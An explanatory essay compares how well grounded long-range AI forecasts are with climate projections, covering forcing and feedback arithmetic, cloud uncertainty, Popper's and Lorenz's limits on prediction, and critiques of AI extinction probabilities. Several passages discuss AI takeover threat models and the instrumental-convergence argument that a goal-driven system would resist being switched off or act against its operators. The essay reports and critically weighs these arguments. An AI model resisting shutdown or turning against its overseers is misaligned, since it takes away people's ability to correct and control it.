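# How well grounded are long-range forecasts of advanced AI, compared with climate projections?

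## What the two kinds of forecast claim, and why they are compared

Climate projections are calculations of how much the Earth will warm, and what the effects will be, if people emit greenhouse gases at a given rate. Governments use them to set emissions targets and decide how high to build sea walls, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body, periodically assesses the research behind them. Long-range forecasting of artificial intelligence (AI) is a younger and much smaller field. Forecasters, many of them in non-profit research groups, try to estimate when AI systems will match people at most kinds of work, what will follow, and how likely it is to go badly wrong.

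Supporters of early action on AI often point to climate policy, where governments also act on harm that is mostly in the future. Critics reply that climate science rests on physics and more than a century of measurements, while predictions about machines that do not exist yet have no such basis. Much of this argument goes wrong because the two sides compare unlike things, such as an observed warming trend with a prediction of extinction, or a chart of computing power with a guess about the world economy in 2100.

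### Forecast, projection and scenario

A forecast is a statement of what will happen, often with a probability. In the IPCC's *Glossary*, a climate forecast starts from a particular state of the climate and estimates how it will actually evolve over a season, a year or a decade. An example is "There is a 70% chance of a warmer than average winter." The forecast includes a probability partly because the climate has chaotic elements, so tiny differences in the starting state grow into large differences later. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, made an AI forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

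A projection states what would happen if certain conditions held. For example, the transient climate response is the warming that would result if carbon dioxide in the air rose by a compound 1% a year until it doubled, which takes 70 years. Nobody expects carbon dioxide to follow exactly that path, and the figure would not be refuted if it didn't. Lifland and colleagues also make projections. One extends the recent pace of AI progress in a straight line, leaving out any further speed-up from AI's own help with research, and reaches a "superhuman AI researcher" by the end of 2027. They use the term for roughly the point at which a company would rather have AI researchers alone than the world's best human researchers with no AI.

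A scenario is a consistent account of one possible future, which planners use without claiming that it is the most likely. In climate work it is often a path of emissions. The online IPCC glossary (2026) defines a "1.5°C pathway" as one that gives between a one-in-two and a two-in-three chance of keeping warming below 1.5°C, or of bringing it back there by around 2100 after an overshoot. The best-known AI scenario is *AI 2027*, a story with specific dates from the AI Futures Project about AI taking over AI research. Readers easily start treating scenarios as forecasts. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam treats *AI 2027* as a forecast when he argues that it overestimates what AI can do in real research work.

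A little arithmetic connects the terms:

P(outcome) = Σ P(scenario) × P(outcome | scenario)

An outcome's overall probability is the sum of its probabilities under each scenario, each multiplied by the probability of that scenario. Climate scientists mostly estimate the probability of an outcome within a given scenario and leave the probability of the scenario open. AI forecasters tend to publish the overall probability, which already includes their own guesses about investment and regulation. Some combine the two approaches. Lifland and colleagues say that a superhuman AI researcher will likely arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". Their forecast is conditional on that one human choice but still includes their guesses about others.

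### From emissions to damage, from investment to harm

The climate chain begins when people burn fuel and clear land, which emits greenhouse gases. Oceans and plants take up part of the carbon dioxide. The rest stays in the air and alters the Earth's energy balance, a change that scientists call radiative forcing and measure in watts per square metre. The planet then warms by an amount that depends on climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Warming causes damage through heat, drought, heavy rain and rising seas, and the amount of damage depends on where people live and how well they have prepared. The steps from emissions to warming are mostly physics, while human conduct governs how much is emitted and how much damage the warming does.

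The AI chain starts with investors, who pay for chips, buildings and electricity. These supply compute, the amount of calculation that developers use to train and run AI systems. Compute helps make these systems capable. Firms and governments then deploy them, and they do good or harm.

Researchers know the early part of this chain best. They have fitted curves, called scaling laws, that relate a model's prediction error to its compute, data and size. But prediction error is different from capability, and the link between them is hard to measure. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) found no metrics for progress towards general machine intelligence. Researchers have since devised several, though none is yet as well established as the thermometer is for measuring temperature. The most influential is the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured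 by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that matches people across most economically valuable work. Deploying it would also take time, so one expert may predict AGI by 2030, another may predict no major effect on jobs until 2045, and both may be right, as Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*.

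Both chains also contain feedback loops. Warming can reduce how much carbon the land and sea absorb, which leaves more in the air. A capable AI system can do AI research and so raise capability further without new investment. The carbon-cycle feedback is one of many terms in climate projections, whereas some AI forecasts depend almost entirely on the AI research feedback.

### What nobody has built yet

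These forecasts concern unbuilt AI systems that would go well beyond anything in use in December 2026, but existing systems have recently become more capable. In November the mathematician Levent Alpoge and Claude, a model from Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #196* (2026), his weekly survey of AI news. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that AI agents at the company now complete on their own 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

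METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. It concluded that the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains the finding in plain language. Outsiders have to take much of this on trust because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

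No publicly known AI can run a research programme without people or do every white-collar job. OpenAI still describes humans as central to its research. METR's latest tests, published in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included tasks that call for judgement. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Much of the disagreement among forecasters is about how far today's systems are from the ones in the forecasts.

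### Four claims about AI

*Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz's review of recent predictions, includes the heading "Time Until What?", a good question to ask of any of them. People conflate at least four claims about AI, and evidence for one can provide almost no support for another.

The date at which a capability arrives is the claim with the most data behind it. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid 2028 in three months. A company with an automated coder would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. New test results accounted for part of the shift, but Kokotajlo had also lowered the bar from AI that reliably completes three-year tasks to AI that reliably completes one-year tasks. The closest link in the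 climate chain is the one from forcing to warming, which also concerns how much response a growing input produces, and hence when that response crosses a threshold. A forecast of the year in which warming will pass 2°C has the same form, except that its threshold is fixed. It needs a path of emissions, just as the AI forecast needs a path of investment.

Forecasters use "takeoff" for the speed of progress after such a milestone, and their argument about it concerns feedback. Lifland and colleagues cite a toy model by researcher Tom Davidson that yields superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) in about a year if better software alone can sustain the feedback loop. Feedbacks also amplify climate warming. For example, when ice melts, the darker surface underneath absorbs more sunlight, which causes more warming. Scientists can watch ice retreat by satellite, whereas METR's heavily redacted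 estimate is among the first measurements of the AI feedback loop.

AI forecasts also make claims about what such systems will do, which their abilities do not determine. Lifland and colleagues hold that companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, meaning to make it reliably pursue the aims its developers intend. No trend in capability implies this, so a reader could accept all their dates and still reject it. The closest match in climate projections is what the IPCC calls climatic impact-drivers, which come between warming and damage. These are physical conditions, such as heatwaves, that may harm, help or make no difference to the people and places they reach. Climate scientists are generally less sure about local rainfall than about the global average temperature, so this step is less certain in climate projections too.

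The probability of catastrophe corresponds to the extreme end of the damage link, and it depends on every link before it. Mowshowitz reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, sees a potential takeover by AI systems within six to twelve months on the present course. Mowshowitz himself considers loss of control during 2027 unlikely but a realistic possibility. Two people can give the same probability for this sort of claim for very different reasons. Suppose one person gives a 50% chance that the relevant AI arrives by some date, a 20% chance that it then turns against its operators, and a 50% chance that nobody stops it. The product is 5%. Another person, certain that the AI will arrive by then, might put the other two chances at 10% and 50% and also get 5%. They agree on the final figure but disagree about when the AI will arrive and how it will behave, which are the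 parts that evidence could bear on.

### How the comparison entered public debate

In June 2023, a columnist at VentureBeat, a technology news site, contrasted the AI industry's prophecies with climate change, which the columnist said had "unequivocal evidence" and hard data on rates of change behind it. The columnist criticized, among other things, an OpenAI post on planning for AGI and an essay in which the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen promised that AI would save the world. The columnist wrote that no one knows the future of AI, and worried that if policymakers listened to such prophecies, regulation might focus on an unlikely apocalypse or utopia and neglect bias, misinformation and lost jobs.

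This is a fair enough verdict on those two texts, since neither was a serious attempt at measurement, but it is lopsided as a comparison of forecasts. The IPCC's "unequivocal" finding is that people have already warmed the planet. Its statements about how warm the planet will be in 2100, and at what cost, are projections with wide ranges and conditions attached.

A year later, *The Researcher Trying to Glimpse the Future of AI* (Henshall, 2024) used the same contrast to make a more hopeful point. Writing in TIME, Henshall asked readers to imagine a world that relied on pundits and chief executives for its views on how to handle climate change. He wrote that AI was more or less in that position. Sam Altman of OpenAI expected human-level systems in the "reasonably close-ish future", while Yann LeCun of Facebook expected a long wait. The article profiled Jaime Sevilla, who wanted to do for AI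 what William Nordhaus had done for climate change. Sevilla founded the research group Epoch AI in 2022, after he and a group of volunteers had gone through hundreds of papers to record the compute and data behind important AI models.

Nordhaus, the economist Epoch admires, joined a simple model of the climate to a model of the economy. He could take the physics from other people, but Epoch had to supply both parts itself. One of Epoch's models gave a 50% chance that, by 2033, AI would be capable of changing society as much as the industrial revolution did, if it were widely available. Yet the personal estimates of Epoch's staff ranged from a decade away to a century.

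There are three positions on this comparison. Some critics regard AI forecasts as guesses presented as numbers. Witkin says in *Against the METR graph* that METR's time-horizon benchmark lends "a sheen of rigor" to a story people already accept, and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a similar criticism of numerical estimates of extinction risk. Others regard AI forecasting as an immature version of climate projection. Sarma and colleagues, for example, ask for influential AI models to face the kind of adversarial scrutiny that climate models get. Still others answer that both fields face deep uncertainty, meaning that experts cannot agree on the right model or on the probabilities. They argue that climate projections also rest on assumptions about economies and technologies that, in the IPCC's words, "may or may not be realized". A person can consistently hold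 more than one of these views, for instance by treating forecasts of arrival dates as immature science and probabilities of extinction as guesswork.

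## Physical law in climate models, and what AI forecasts have in its place

The physics that critics have in mind when they compare climate projections with AI forecasts is largely one calculation of how much the planet warms if the carbon dioxide in the air doubles. The calculation fits on a page. Its first steps use laws that physicists have tested for more than a century, but its last step depends on clouds, which no computer can yet simulate in detail for the whole planet. AI forecasting has no calculation of this kind, and people disagree about how much that matters and whether general arguments can partly replace it.

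### From carbon dioxide to degrees

Carbon dioxide absorbs infrared radiation that would otherwise escape to space. Since the late 1990s climate scientists have approximated the radiative forcing from extra carbon dioxide with a simple formula:

ΔF = 5.35 × ln(C / C₀)

Here C₀ is the old concentration, C is the new one, and ΔF is the forcing in watts per square metre. The formula uses a logarithm because the gas already absorbs nearly all the radiation at the centre of its main absorption band, so additional gas acts mostly at the band's edges. Each doubling therefore adds about the same forcing, 5.35 × 0.693, or 3.71 watts per square metre.

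The IPCC's latest assessment changes this figure only a little. In the relevant chapter, *The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks and Climate Sensitivity*, Forster, Storelvmo and colleagues (2021) raise it to 3.75 because of better data on which wavelengths carbon dioxide absorbs. They then add 0.18 for quick changes in the air, clouds and plants that happen before the surface warms, for a total of 3.93, give or take 12%. The old formula is also close to their estimate for the industrial era. Carbon dioxide rose from 278 parts per million in 1750 to 410 in 2019, which gives a forcing of 2.08 by the formula and 2.16 in the chapter.

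A warmer planet radiates more energy, and this is what eventually stops the warming. By the Stefan–Boltzmann law, emission rises with the fourth power of temperature. At the Earth's average surface temperature of about 15 °C, each extra degree makes the surface emit about 5.4 watts more per square metre. The greenhouse effect holds back roughly 40% of that, so a little over 3 watts reach space. More careful calculations give 3.22. If nothing else changed, the planet would warm until the extra emission cancelled the forcing:

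ΔT = 3.93 / 3.22 ≈ 1.2 °C

Other things do change as the planet warms. Air holds about 7% more water vapour per degree, and water vapour is itself a greenhouse gas. Snow and ice retreat, and clouds change. Each of these feedbacks alters the energy balance, measured in watts per square metre per degree of warming. The warming from a doubling is the forcing divided by what remains after subtracting the feedbacks from the 3.22. The table uses the strengths and ranges that Forster and colleagues assess, and its last column gives the resulting warming as each feedback is added.

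| Process | Strength (W/m² per °C; positive amplifies warming) | Very likely range | Warming per doubling with this and the rows above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra radiation from a warmer planet | −3.22 | −3.4 to −3.0 | 1.2 °C |
| Water vapour, and how air temperature changes with height | +1.30 | 1.1 to 1.5 | 2.0 °C |
| Snow and ice | +0.35 | 0.10 to 0.60 | 2.5 °C |
| Clouds | +0.42 | −0.10 to 0.94 | 3.4 °C |
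| Plants and atmospheric chemistry | −0.01 | −0.27 to 0.25 | 3.4 °C |

The chapter's final best estimate of climate sensitivity is 3 °C, somewhat lower than this sum, because it also uses evidence from past climates and from the warming so far. The likely range is 2.5 to 4 °C, and the very likely range is 2 to 5 °C.

Because the feedbacks are in the denominator, a modest error in one of them can become a large error in the answer. With the cloud feedback at the bottom of its range and everything else unchanged, a doubling of CO2 produces 2.3 °C of warming. At the top of the range, it produces 6.1 °C. Varying the water-vapour feedback across its range moves the result only between 2.9 and 4.1 °C. The water-vapour range is narrower because thermodynamics fixes most of the feedback, and because satellite data and models give similar values for it (1.85 and 1.77, before subtracting the offsetting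 effect of faster warming high in the tropical atmosphere).

### Clouds and parameterization

Climate models divide the atmosphere into a grid of cells and calculate the motion of air using the Navier–Stokes equations, the standard equations for fluids. In 2022 the US Department of Energy ran a new model on Frontier, then the world's most powerful supercomputer, with cells about three kilometres across, but clouds can be only metres wide. Tapio Schneider, a climate physicist at Caltech, told Quanta Magazine that resolving low clouds would take something like 100 billion times the computing power now available (*Climate Physicists Face the Ghosts in Their Machines*).

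Modellers therefore use parameterizations, simplified formulas that stand in for processes too small to compute. A cloud parameterization might take the average humidity and temperature of a cell and return the share of the cell covered by cloud. The formula contains adjustable numbers, which modellers tune until the model reproduces past data. Because the data are patchy, they also rely on intuition. "You have to guess a little bit," George Matheou, who studies clouds at the University of Connecticut, told Quanta Magazine. Differences in how models treat clouds account for more than half of the variation between their predictions, and Matheou says an error of 2 or 3% in cloud cover can change the predicted warming by several degrees.

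Climate projections follow only partly from physical law. The forcing and the water-vapour feedback follow from it almost entirely, but the cloud feedback comes from both physics and a good deal of fitting.

The fitting has outside checks, though. Forster and colleagues divided the world's clouds into seven types, estimated a feedback for each from the best evidence available, and added them up, rather than simply taking the total from global models. Theory explains the feedback from tropical high clouds well. As the climate warms, the lower atmosphere deepens and these clouds rise, so their tops stay at about the same temperature. They therefore send no more heat to space even though the surface below has warmed, which amplifies the warming. Satellite records and fine-scale simulations support the theory, and Forster and colleagues have high confidence in this feedback.

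Low clouds over the subtropical oceans were harder, because theory predicts two opposing effects. Warmer water makes the clouds mix with more of the dry air above them, which thins them. A stronger lid of warm air over the cloud layer traps moisture, which thickens the clouds. Theory alone couldn't establish which effect is larger, so researchers used satellite records of how cloud cover varies with the seasons and from year to year, and large-eddy simulations, which compute a small patch of cloud in great detail. The thinning effect is larger, so these clouds amplify warming too. This work has helped halve the uncertainty in the overall cloud feedback since the IPCC's 2013 assessment. The chapter still reports low confidence in its estimate for the spreading tops of tropical storm clouds.

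Better cloud physics has not always made models agree more closely. Several recent models represent liquid droplets in the cold clouds of the Southern Ocean more realistically than their predecessors did. That correction weakened a cooling effect and raised their climate sensitivity, in some models above 5 °C. Some of the most sensitive models fitted the observed warming and the evidence from past climates less well. The assessment therefore based its range for climate sensitivity on several kinds of evidence and did not directly use the models' own spread.

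Some climate scientists now want to do without most of the equations. Chris Bretherton and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI trained a neural network called ACE2 on about 50 years of atmospheric data. In a test over 23 years, it predicted conditions one season ahead nearly as well as the best physics-based model. Researchers fiercely debate whether it can project a century ahead, because a network trained on the past may fail in an unprecedented climate. Sarat Sreepathi, who coordinated the development of the Department of Energy's model, told Quanta Magazine that he might have a bit more confidence in predictions based on physical principles. A trend fitted to past AI capability may also fail in unprecedented conditions, and there is no physics-based model to compare it with.

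### How independent evidence narrowed the range

In 1979, a panel led by the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated climate sensitivity at between 1.5 and 4.5 °C. The IPCC gave the same likely range in 2013, after 34 years of improvements in computers. *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence* (Sherwood, Webb and colleagues, 2020) narrowed the range by combining three kinds of evidence in one calculation.

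One line of evidence was the sum of feedbacks, much as in the table above. Another was the warming since the nineteenth century, compared with the forcing that caused it and the heat still flowing into the oceans. This evidence rules out low sensitivities well but high ones poorly, because particles from burning fuel have cooled the planet by an uncertain amount, between 0.6 and 2.0 watts per square metre according to Forster and colleagues, and may have hidden part of the response to greenhouse gases. The remaining evidence came from ancient climates, especially the last ice age. If sensitivity were well above 4.5 °C, the planet should have been colder then than chemical and fossil traces indicate, which Sherwood and colleagues regard as strong evidence against such values.

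Bayes' theorem combines the three. If S is the sensitivity and E₁, E₂ and E₃ are the pieces of evidence, then

p(S | E₁, E₂, E₃) ∝ p(S) × p(E₁ | S) × p(E₂ | S) × p(E₃ | S)

The probability of a value for climate sensitivity, given all the evidence, is proportional to its starting probability times the chance of seeing each piece of evidence if that value were true. Suppose there are three pieces of evidence, each a third as likely if the sensitivity is 1.5 °C as it is if the sensitivity is 3 °C. Each piece alone reduces the odds of 1.5 °C relative to 3 °C by a factor of three, and together they reduce them by a factor of 27. This multiplication is valid only if the errors in the three are independent. Satellite readings, thermometer records and the shells of ancient plankton can all give wrong estimates, but they are unlikely to be wrong in the same way.

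The result was a 66% range of 2.6 to 3.9 °C, which stayed within 2.3 to 4.5 °C when Sherwood and colleagues varied their assumptions. Interpreting each kind of evidence still requires structural assumptions that, as they acknowledge, nobody can prove, so expert opinion may play a large role. The ice age evidence is a particular worry because *The radiative feedback continuum from Snowball Earth to an ice-free hothouse* points out that feedbacks can vary with the climate itself, so an icy planet may respond differently from a warm one.

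Researchers still disagree about climate sensitivity. Models with low sensitivity do not match satellite measurements of the Earth's energy imbalance, according to *Observed trend in Earth energy imbalance may provide a constraint* (2025), the Norwegian climate institute CICERO's summary of a study in *Science*. Recent data have also made it harder to exclude the most sensitive models, as *Recent Temperature and Energy Imbalance Trends Point to Higher Estimates* reports. Two other papers applied Sherwood and colleagues' Bayesian method to new evidence about clouds. *Observational constraints from global ice-phase fraction indicate moderate climate sensitivity* found a value in the middle of the range, and *Recent cloud controlling factor analyses indicate higher climate sensitivity* found a higher one. Unlike people who disagree about AI catastrophe, these researchers have an equation that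 they all accept. They disagree about the size of one or two of its terms, and they know which measurements would help to settle the disagreement.

### The argument that AI risk has no theory

Narayanan and Kapoor make this gap central to their case in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. They argue that a forecaster can persuade a sceptic of a probability by citing similar past cases, by deducing it from a trusted model of the world, or by asking for trust in the forecaster's own judgement. Their example of deduction comes from Sherlock Holmes, who announces a two-in-three chance of catching a suspect. Holmes can be that exact because he has worked out that the man is searching six plaster busts for a hidden jewel, and the only thing he doesn't know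 is which bust contains it.

Real life is rarely so tidy, but Narayanan and Kapoor allow one exception among threats to human survival. For an asteroid impact, scientists can estimate the probability in a few steps. They have observed thousands of small impacts, which show how frequency falls as energy rises. They extend that relationship to impacts larger than any on record. Then they work out, from nuclear test data and some physics, how much energy would raise enough dust to darken the sky and ruin world agriculture. If impacts above that threshold arrive at an average rate λ, the chance of at least one in t years is

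P = 1 − e^(−λt)

which is close to λt when the product is small. An invented rate of one per million years, for instance, would give about one chance in 10,000 per century. The method works, Narayanan and Kapoor say, only because the system is purely physical. With AI, the unknowns are technological progress and how people govern it. The nearest thing to a deduction that they find is an estimate of the computing power AGI would need, based on guesses about the brain's own computation. They consider the assumptions behind it far weaker than the asteroid ones, and add that it does not even touch the question of whether people would lose control.

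They are right on the central point. Nobody has published a model that derives a probability of AI catastrophe from measured quantities, as the asteroid calculation derives its probability. Some well-known probabilities come from multiplying several guesses, as in the earlier 5% example, and the multiplication adds no knowledge to the guesses.

However, asteroids are an unusually easy case, and most serious risks would fail the same test. Climate scientists have not deduced a probability that warming will cause a famine or a war. Even for the physical steps from emissions to temperature, the IPCC used judgement to widen some of its ranges, to allow for errors that several studies might share. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that no model can estimate the probability that the model itself is wrong. This applies equally to AI forecasts and to the upper limit on climate sensitivity, in which Forster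 and colleagues have only medium confidence.

One of the essay's readers raised a better objection to the climate comparison than any in the essay itself, pointing out that it is hard to say what doing nothing about AI risk would mean. Companies already try to make their systems controllable as an ordinary part of building a product that works, so a probability of catastrophe "without safety work" refers to a world that nobody can describe very clearly. By contrast, researchers can calculate asteroid risk as if people did nothing, and they can at least describe a world in which people emit greenhouse gases and make no effort to cut them. Theory would not give AI forecasts a clear baseline, since forecasters would have to decide what to hold constant even if they had a perfect model.

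A lack of theory doesn't support a low probability either. Another reader pointed out that Narayanan and Kapoor predict that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, even though they say nobody can model the system involved. They answer the general worry by saying that the burden of proof falls on people who want to limit others' freedom. That may be a good rule for governments, but it is not evidence that the risk is small. They also describe their objection as empirical and say it could in principle change, though they don't expect it to.

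### Popper on predicting discoveries

The philosopher Karl Popper had a more sweeping objection that does not depend on the state of the evidence. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) he argued that the growth of knowledge strongly affects the course of history, that no rational method can predict the future growth of knowledge, and that nobody can therefore predict that course. The reason for the second claim is that anyone who could say today exactly what scientists will discover in ten years would already have made part of the discovery.

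A recent book chapter on world politics, *Global Warming and Artificial Intelligence*, applies the same reasoning to AI, crediting Nassim Taleb, who wrote *The Black Swan*. Predicting the future of AI would require knowing which technologies are coming, and a society that knew this could probably start building them at once. In Taleb's example, a Stone Age forecaster who could describe the wheel well enough to predict it would already have invented it.

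The argument is sound for the content of a discovery but much weaker for its date. In 2025 someone could have given a 10% chance that the Riemann hypothesis would be proved within two years without knowing any of the proof. That person would have needed evidence about how fast the tools of mathematics were improving, and might have been badly wrong, but the forecast would not have contradicted itself. Most forecasts of AGI are of this sort, specifying a level of performance and a year but not the method.

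Popper also accepted conditional predictions, and climate projections are conditional because they take emissions as given. Popper's argument applies to predicting emissions as much as to predicting AI, because emissions in 2080 depend on inventions that nobody has made, such as better batteries or cheaper ways to make steel. Kate Marvel, a climate scientist quoted in the same chapter, says she knows exactly which physical laws each molecule of air must obey and that "there is no equivalent for human beings."

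AI forecasters can take investment as given, but this helps them less, because what a given amount of compute achieves depends partly on algorithms that have not yet been discovered. The more new ideas AGI requires, the more strongly Popper's argument applies to AI forecasts. If developers could reach AGI by scaling up existing methods, a projection from compute would depend on few undiscovered steps, and scaling laws would be a reasonable, if incomplete, substitute for theory. If AGI needs several ideas that no one has had, forecasters who project from compute are assuming the very thing they set out to predict. Those who expect AI systems to take over the research must also predict what a better researcher than themselves will find. Popper applied his argument to calculating machines as well as human scientists, and held that neither can predict their own future results.

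### What brains and goals can show

Many people who take long-range AI forecasts seriously claim to have a theory, consisting of two general arguments, though they do not usually claim to have an equation.

One argument begins with the human brain, a physical object that weighs about 1.4 kilograms, runs on roughly 20 watts and can learn mathematics, carpentry or law. Billions of these brains exist, so no law of nature can forbid general intelligence. If a brain's abilities come from the way it processes information, other materials could in principle do the same processing. The human level doesn't look like a natural ceiling either, because evolution had to fit the brain through a birth canal and feed it on what a forager could gather, and engineers face neither limit.

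A sceptic can reject the premise about information processing, but it is fairly modest, and the success of today's systems at tasks that once required people makes it easier to accept. However, it implies little about timing. Birds showed throughout human history that heavier-than-air flight was possible, but studying them would not have told anyone that a powered aeroplane would first fly in 1903. To get a date from brains, a forecaster also has to estimate how much computation they perform and assume that a machine would need about as much. Narayanan and Kapoor object to these additions.

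The other argument, made by both the computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is that very different goals lead to some of the same intermediate steps. A system whose goal is to cure a disease and one whose goal is to win at chess can both do better with more computing power, more money and nobody switching them off. In a toy case with ten possible end states of the world, a system can reach only one of them if it lets its operators turn it off, and can reach the other nine if it keeps running. If its goal is set by ranking the ten states at random, there is a nine in ten chance that the top-ranked state requires it to keep running. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved more general theorems of this kind in 2021.

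This is real theory, with premises and a conclusion, but the 90% figure depends on how the states are counted. If some of the nine are treated as variations of a single state, so that only three remain, the figure drops to 75%. A more serious problem is that developers do not choose goals at random. They train systems to follow instructions and accept correction, with imperfect results, and the theorem does not cover how well that training works. It also assumes that a system pursues its goals consistently over long periods, which a forecaster would need to show separately.

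Even if the tendency is real, we can infer little from it about how much harm would follow. Narayanan and Kapoor read the reasons forecasters gave for their estimates in a large tournament on existential risk. One forecaster accepted the argument about resources but saw less cause for worry, because an AI might look for them in space and leave the Earth alone.

Arguments like these can show that something is possible, or which way a pressure acts. In the previous section's product of probabilities, they justify nonzero values for AGI arriving and for it acting against its operators, but they are compatible with almost any value above zero. Climate science was once in a similar position. Svante Arrhenius calculated the warming effect of carbon dioxide in 1896, and Knut Ångström disputed the result in 1900. Arrhenius had the direction right, but an accurate magnitude took generations of measurement.

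The subtropical clouds are perhaps the closest parallel to the AI case. Theorists had good arguments both that warming would thin them and that it would thicken them, and observations showed which effect was larger. Resources are useful for almost any goal, which is a reason to expect a capable AI system to seek them, but training for obedience is a reason to expect that it won't. There is no agreed way yet to measure which influence would be stronger in a system that hasn't been built.

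## Whether an end state can be predicted when the path cannot

Some people who expect AI development to end in catastrophe accept that they cannot say how or when it will happen. They argue that they don't need to, because the end of a process can be easier to predict than its course. They often cite climate projections as a precedent, since scientists project temperatures in 2100 although nobody can forecast the weather two months from now.

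### Lorenz's two kinds of prediction

Weather forecasts fail because small errors grow. Lorenz (1975), in *Climatic Predictability*, reviewed how fast. In the computer models of the time, the difference between two nearly identical states of the atmosphere doubled every two to four days. Better instruments help less than one might expect, because eddies too small to measure disturb the larger flow. Edward Lorenz, the meteorologist whose work founded modern chaos theory, estimated that these alone would produce temperature errors of about 1 °C within a day or so, which would then double every three days:

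error on day t ≈ 1 °C × 2^((t − 1)/3)

This gives an error of 2 °C on day 4 and 8 °C on day 10. The error grows more slowly as it gets larger, and eventually the forecast is no better than a realistic day picked at random. Lorenz put the absolute limit at a few weeks.

The limit may be looser than that. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, searched for the starting conditions that would have given GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model, its best forecasts for 2020. Errors at ten days fell by 86%, and some skill lasted beyond 30 days. But nobody has yet shown how to find such starting conditions in real time. In a second model the same conditions cut errors by at most 21%, so some of the corrections probably made up for GraphCast's own faults. GraphCast is also coarse. *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning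 Weather Models* (2026) uses a version with cells one degree across, about 110 kilometres at the equator, and limits its findings to large-scale weather, whereas Lorenz's limit comes from the small scales.

Lorenz treated climate as the statistics of weather over a long period and distinguished two kinds of prediction about it. The first describes how those statistics will change over time, for instance whether next winter will be colder than normal. The second describes how they would differ if an outside condition changed, and Lorenz's example was a doubling of carbon dioxide. Today's climate projections are of this second kind, so they avoid the problem of predicting the path. Lorenz thought people would want the first kind but might have to settle for the second.

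Climate scientists now call weather forecasting an initial value problem and climate projection mostly a boundary value problem. The climate scientist Gavin Schmidt explains in *¡AI Caramba!* (2024) that the boundary values include greenhouse gases, sunlight, the Earth's orbit and particles in the air. A model can forecast next week's weather well without tracking any of these. Schmidt points out that GraphCast and similar systems have no climate sensitivity.

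The equations Lorenz published in 1963 describe a system whose long-run behavior can be predicted even though its exact path cannot. *Weather, Climate and the Nature of Predictability* illustrates how the solution traces a figure with two lobes over a long run. A tiny error in the starting point soon makes it impossible to say which lobe the system is in, but the figure stays the same. Adding a small, steady push to the equations makes the system spend more of its time in one lobe, and a researcher can calculate the share of time it spends there without predicting individual jumps between lobes.

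Averaging is much of the reason long-term temperature can be predicted when individual years cannot. Global temperature varies by roughly 0.1 °C from year to year for reasons such as El Niño. If these variations were independent, they would shift a 20-year average by only about 0.1/√20, or 0.02 °C, which is far less than the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide.

However, boundary conditions determine the long-run statistics only in what Lorenz called a transitive system, which has one possible climate for each set of conditions. An intransitive system has several, and which one lasts may depend on chance. Scientists therefore had to establish that the Earth's climate was predictable. In 1975 Lorenz did not know which kind of system the Earth was, and mentioned a conjecture that it might switch between ice ages and warm periods with no outside cause. A year later, James Hays, John Imbrie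 and Nicholas Shackleton tied the timing of the ice ages to slow changes in the Earth's orbit, which is a boundary condition.

### Easy calls and hard calls

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to stop the development of advanced AI. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* divides questions about the future into hard calls and easy calls, and they count the arrival date of dangerous AI as a hard call. Their online supplement *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* gives the example of the physicist Leo Szilard. He wrote to warn the United States about nuclear weapons in 1939, but he could not have said that the first test was six years away.

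The story of an AI takeover in the middle of the book is not a forecast either. *Resources for Part II* acknowledges that each step in such a story can be plausible while the whole is very unlikely. Yudkowsky and Soares think the outcome is more predictable than the path because many paths lead to it. They think it is easy to predict that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone.

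In *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, Quirk quotes two everyday examples of a predictable outcome reached by an unpredictable path. Nobody knows which numbers a lottery player will choose or which will come up, but the player will almost certainly lose. Nobody can track every molecule in a glass of hot water, but an ice cube dropped into it will melt.

Both predictions are safe because we can count the possibilities and know how to weight them. If a lottery draws six numbers from 49, a ticket has one chance in 13,983,816 of matching them all, because the machine makes every combination equally likely. Physics supplies a similar rule for molecules. For a 20-gram ice cube in plenty of water at 80 °C, the arrangements in which it has melted outnumber the frozen ones by a factor of roughly e^(4 × 10^23). Without a count of this sort, not knowing the details gives us no reason to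 expect one outcome over another.

Yudkowsky and Soares make the corresponding argument about AI, writing that a mature AI's preferences are almost impossible to predict and therefore very unlikely to match human ones. Their argument has the same gap as the theorem about randomly ranked goals, because developers train AI for particular behaviour and nobody knows how likely a match is after that training.

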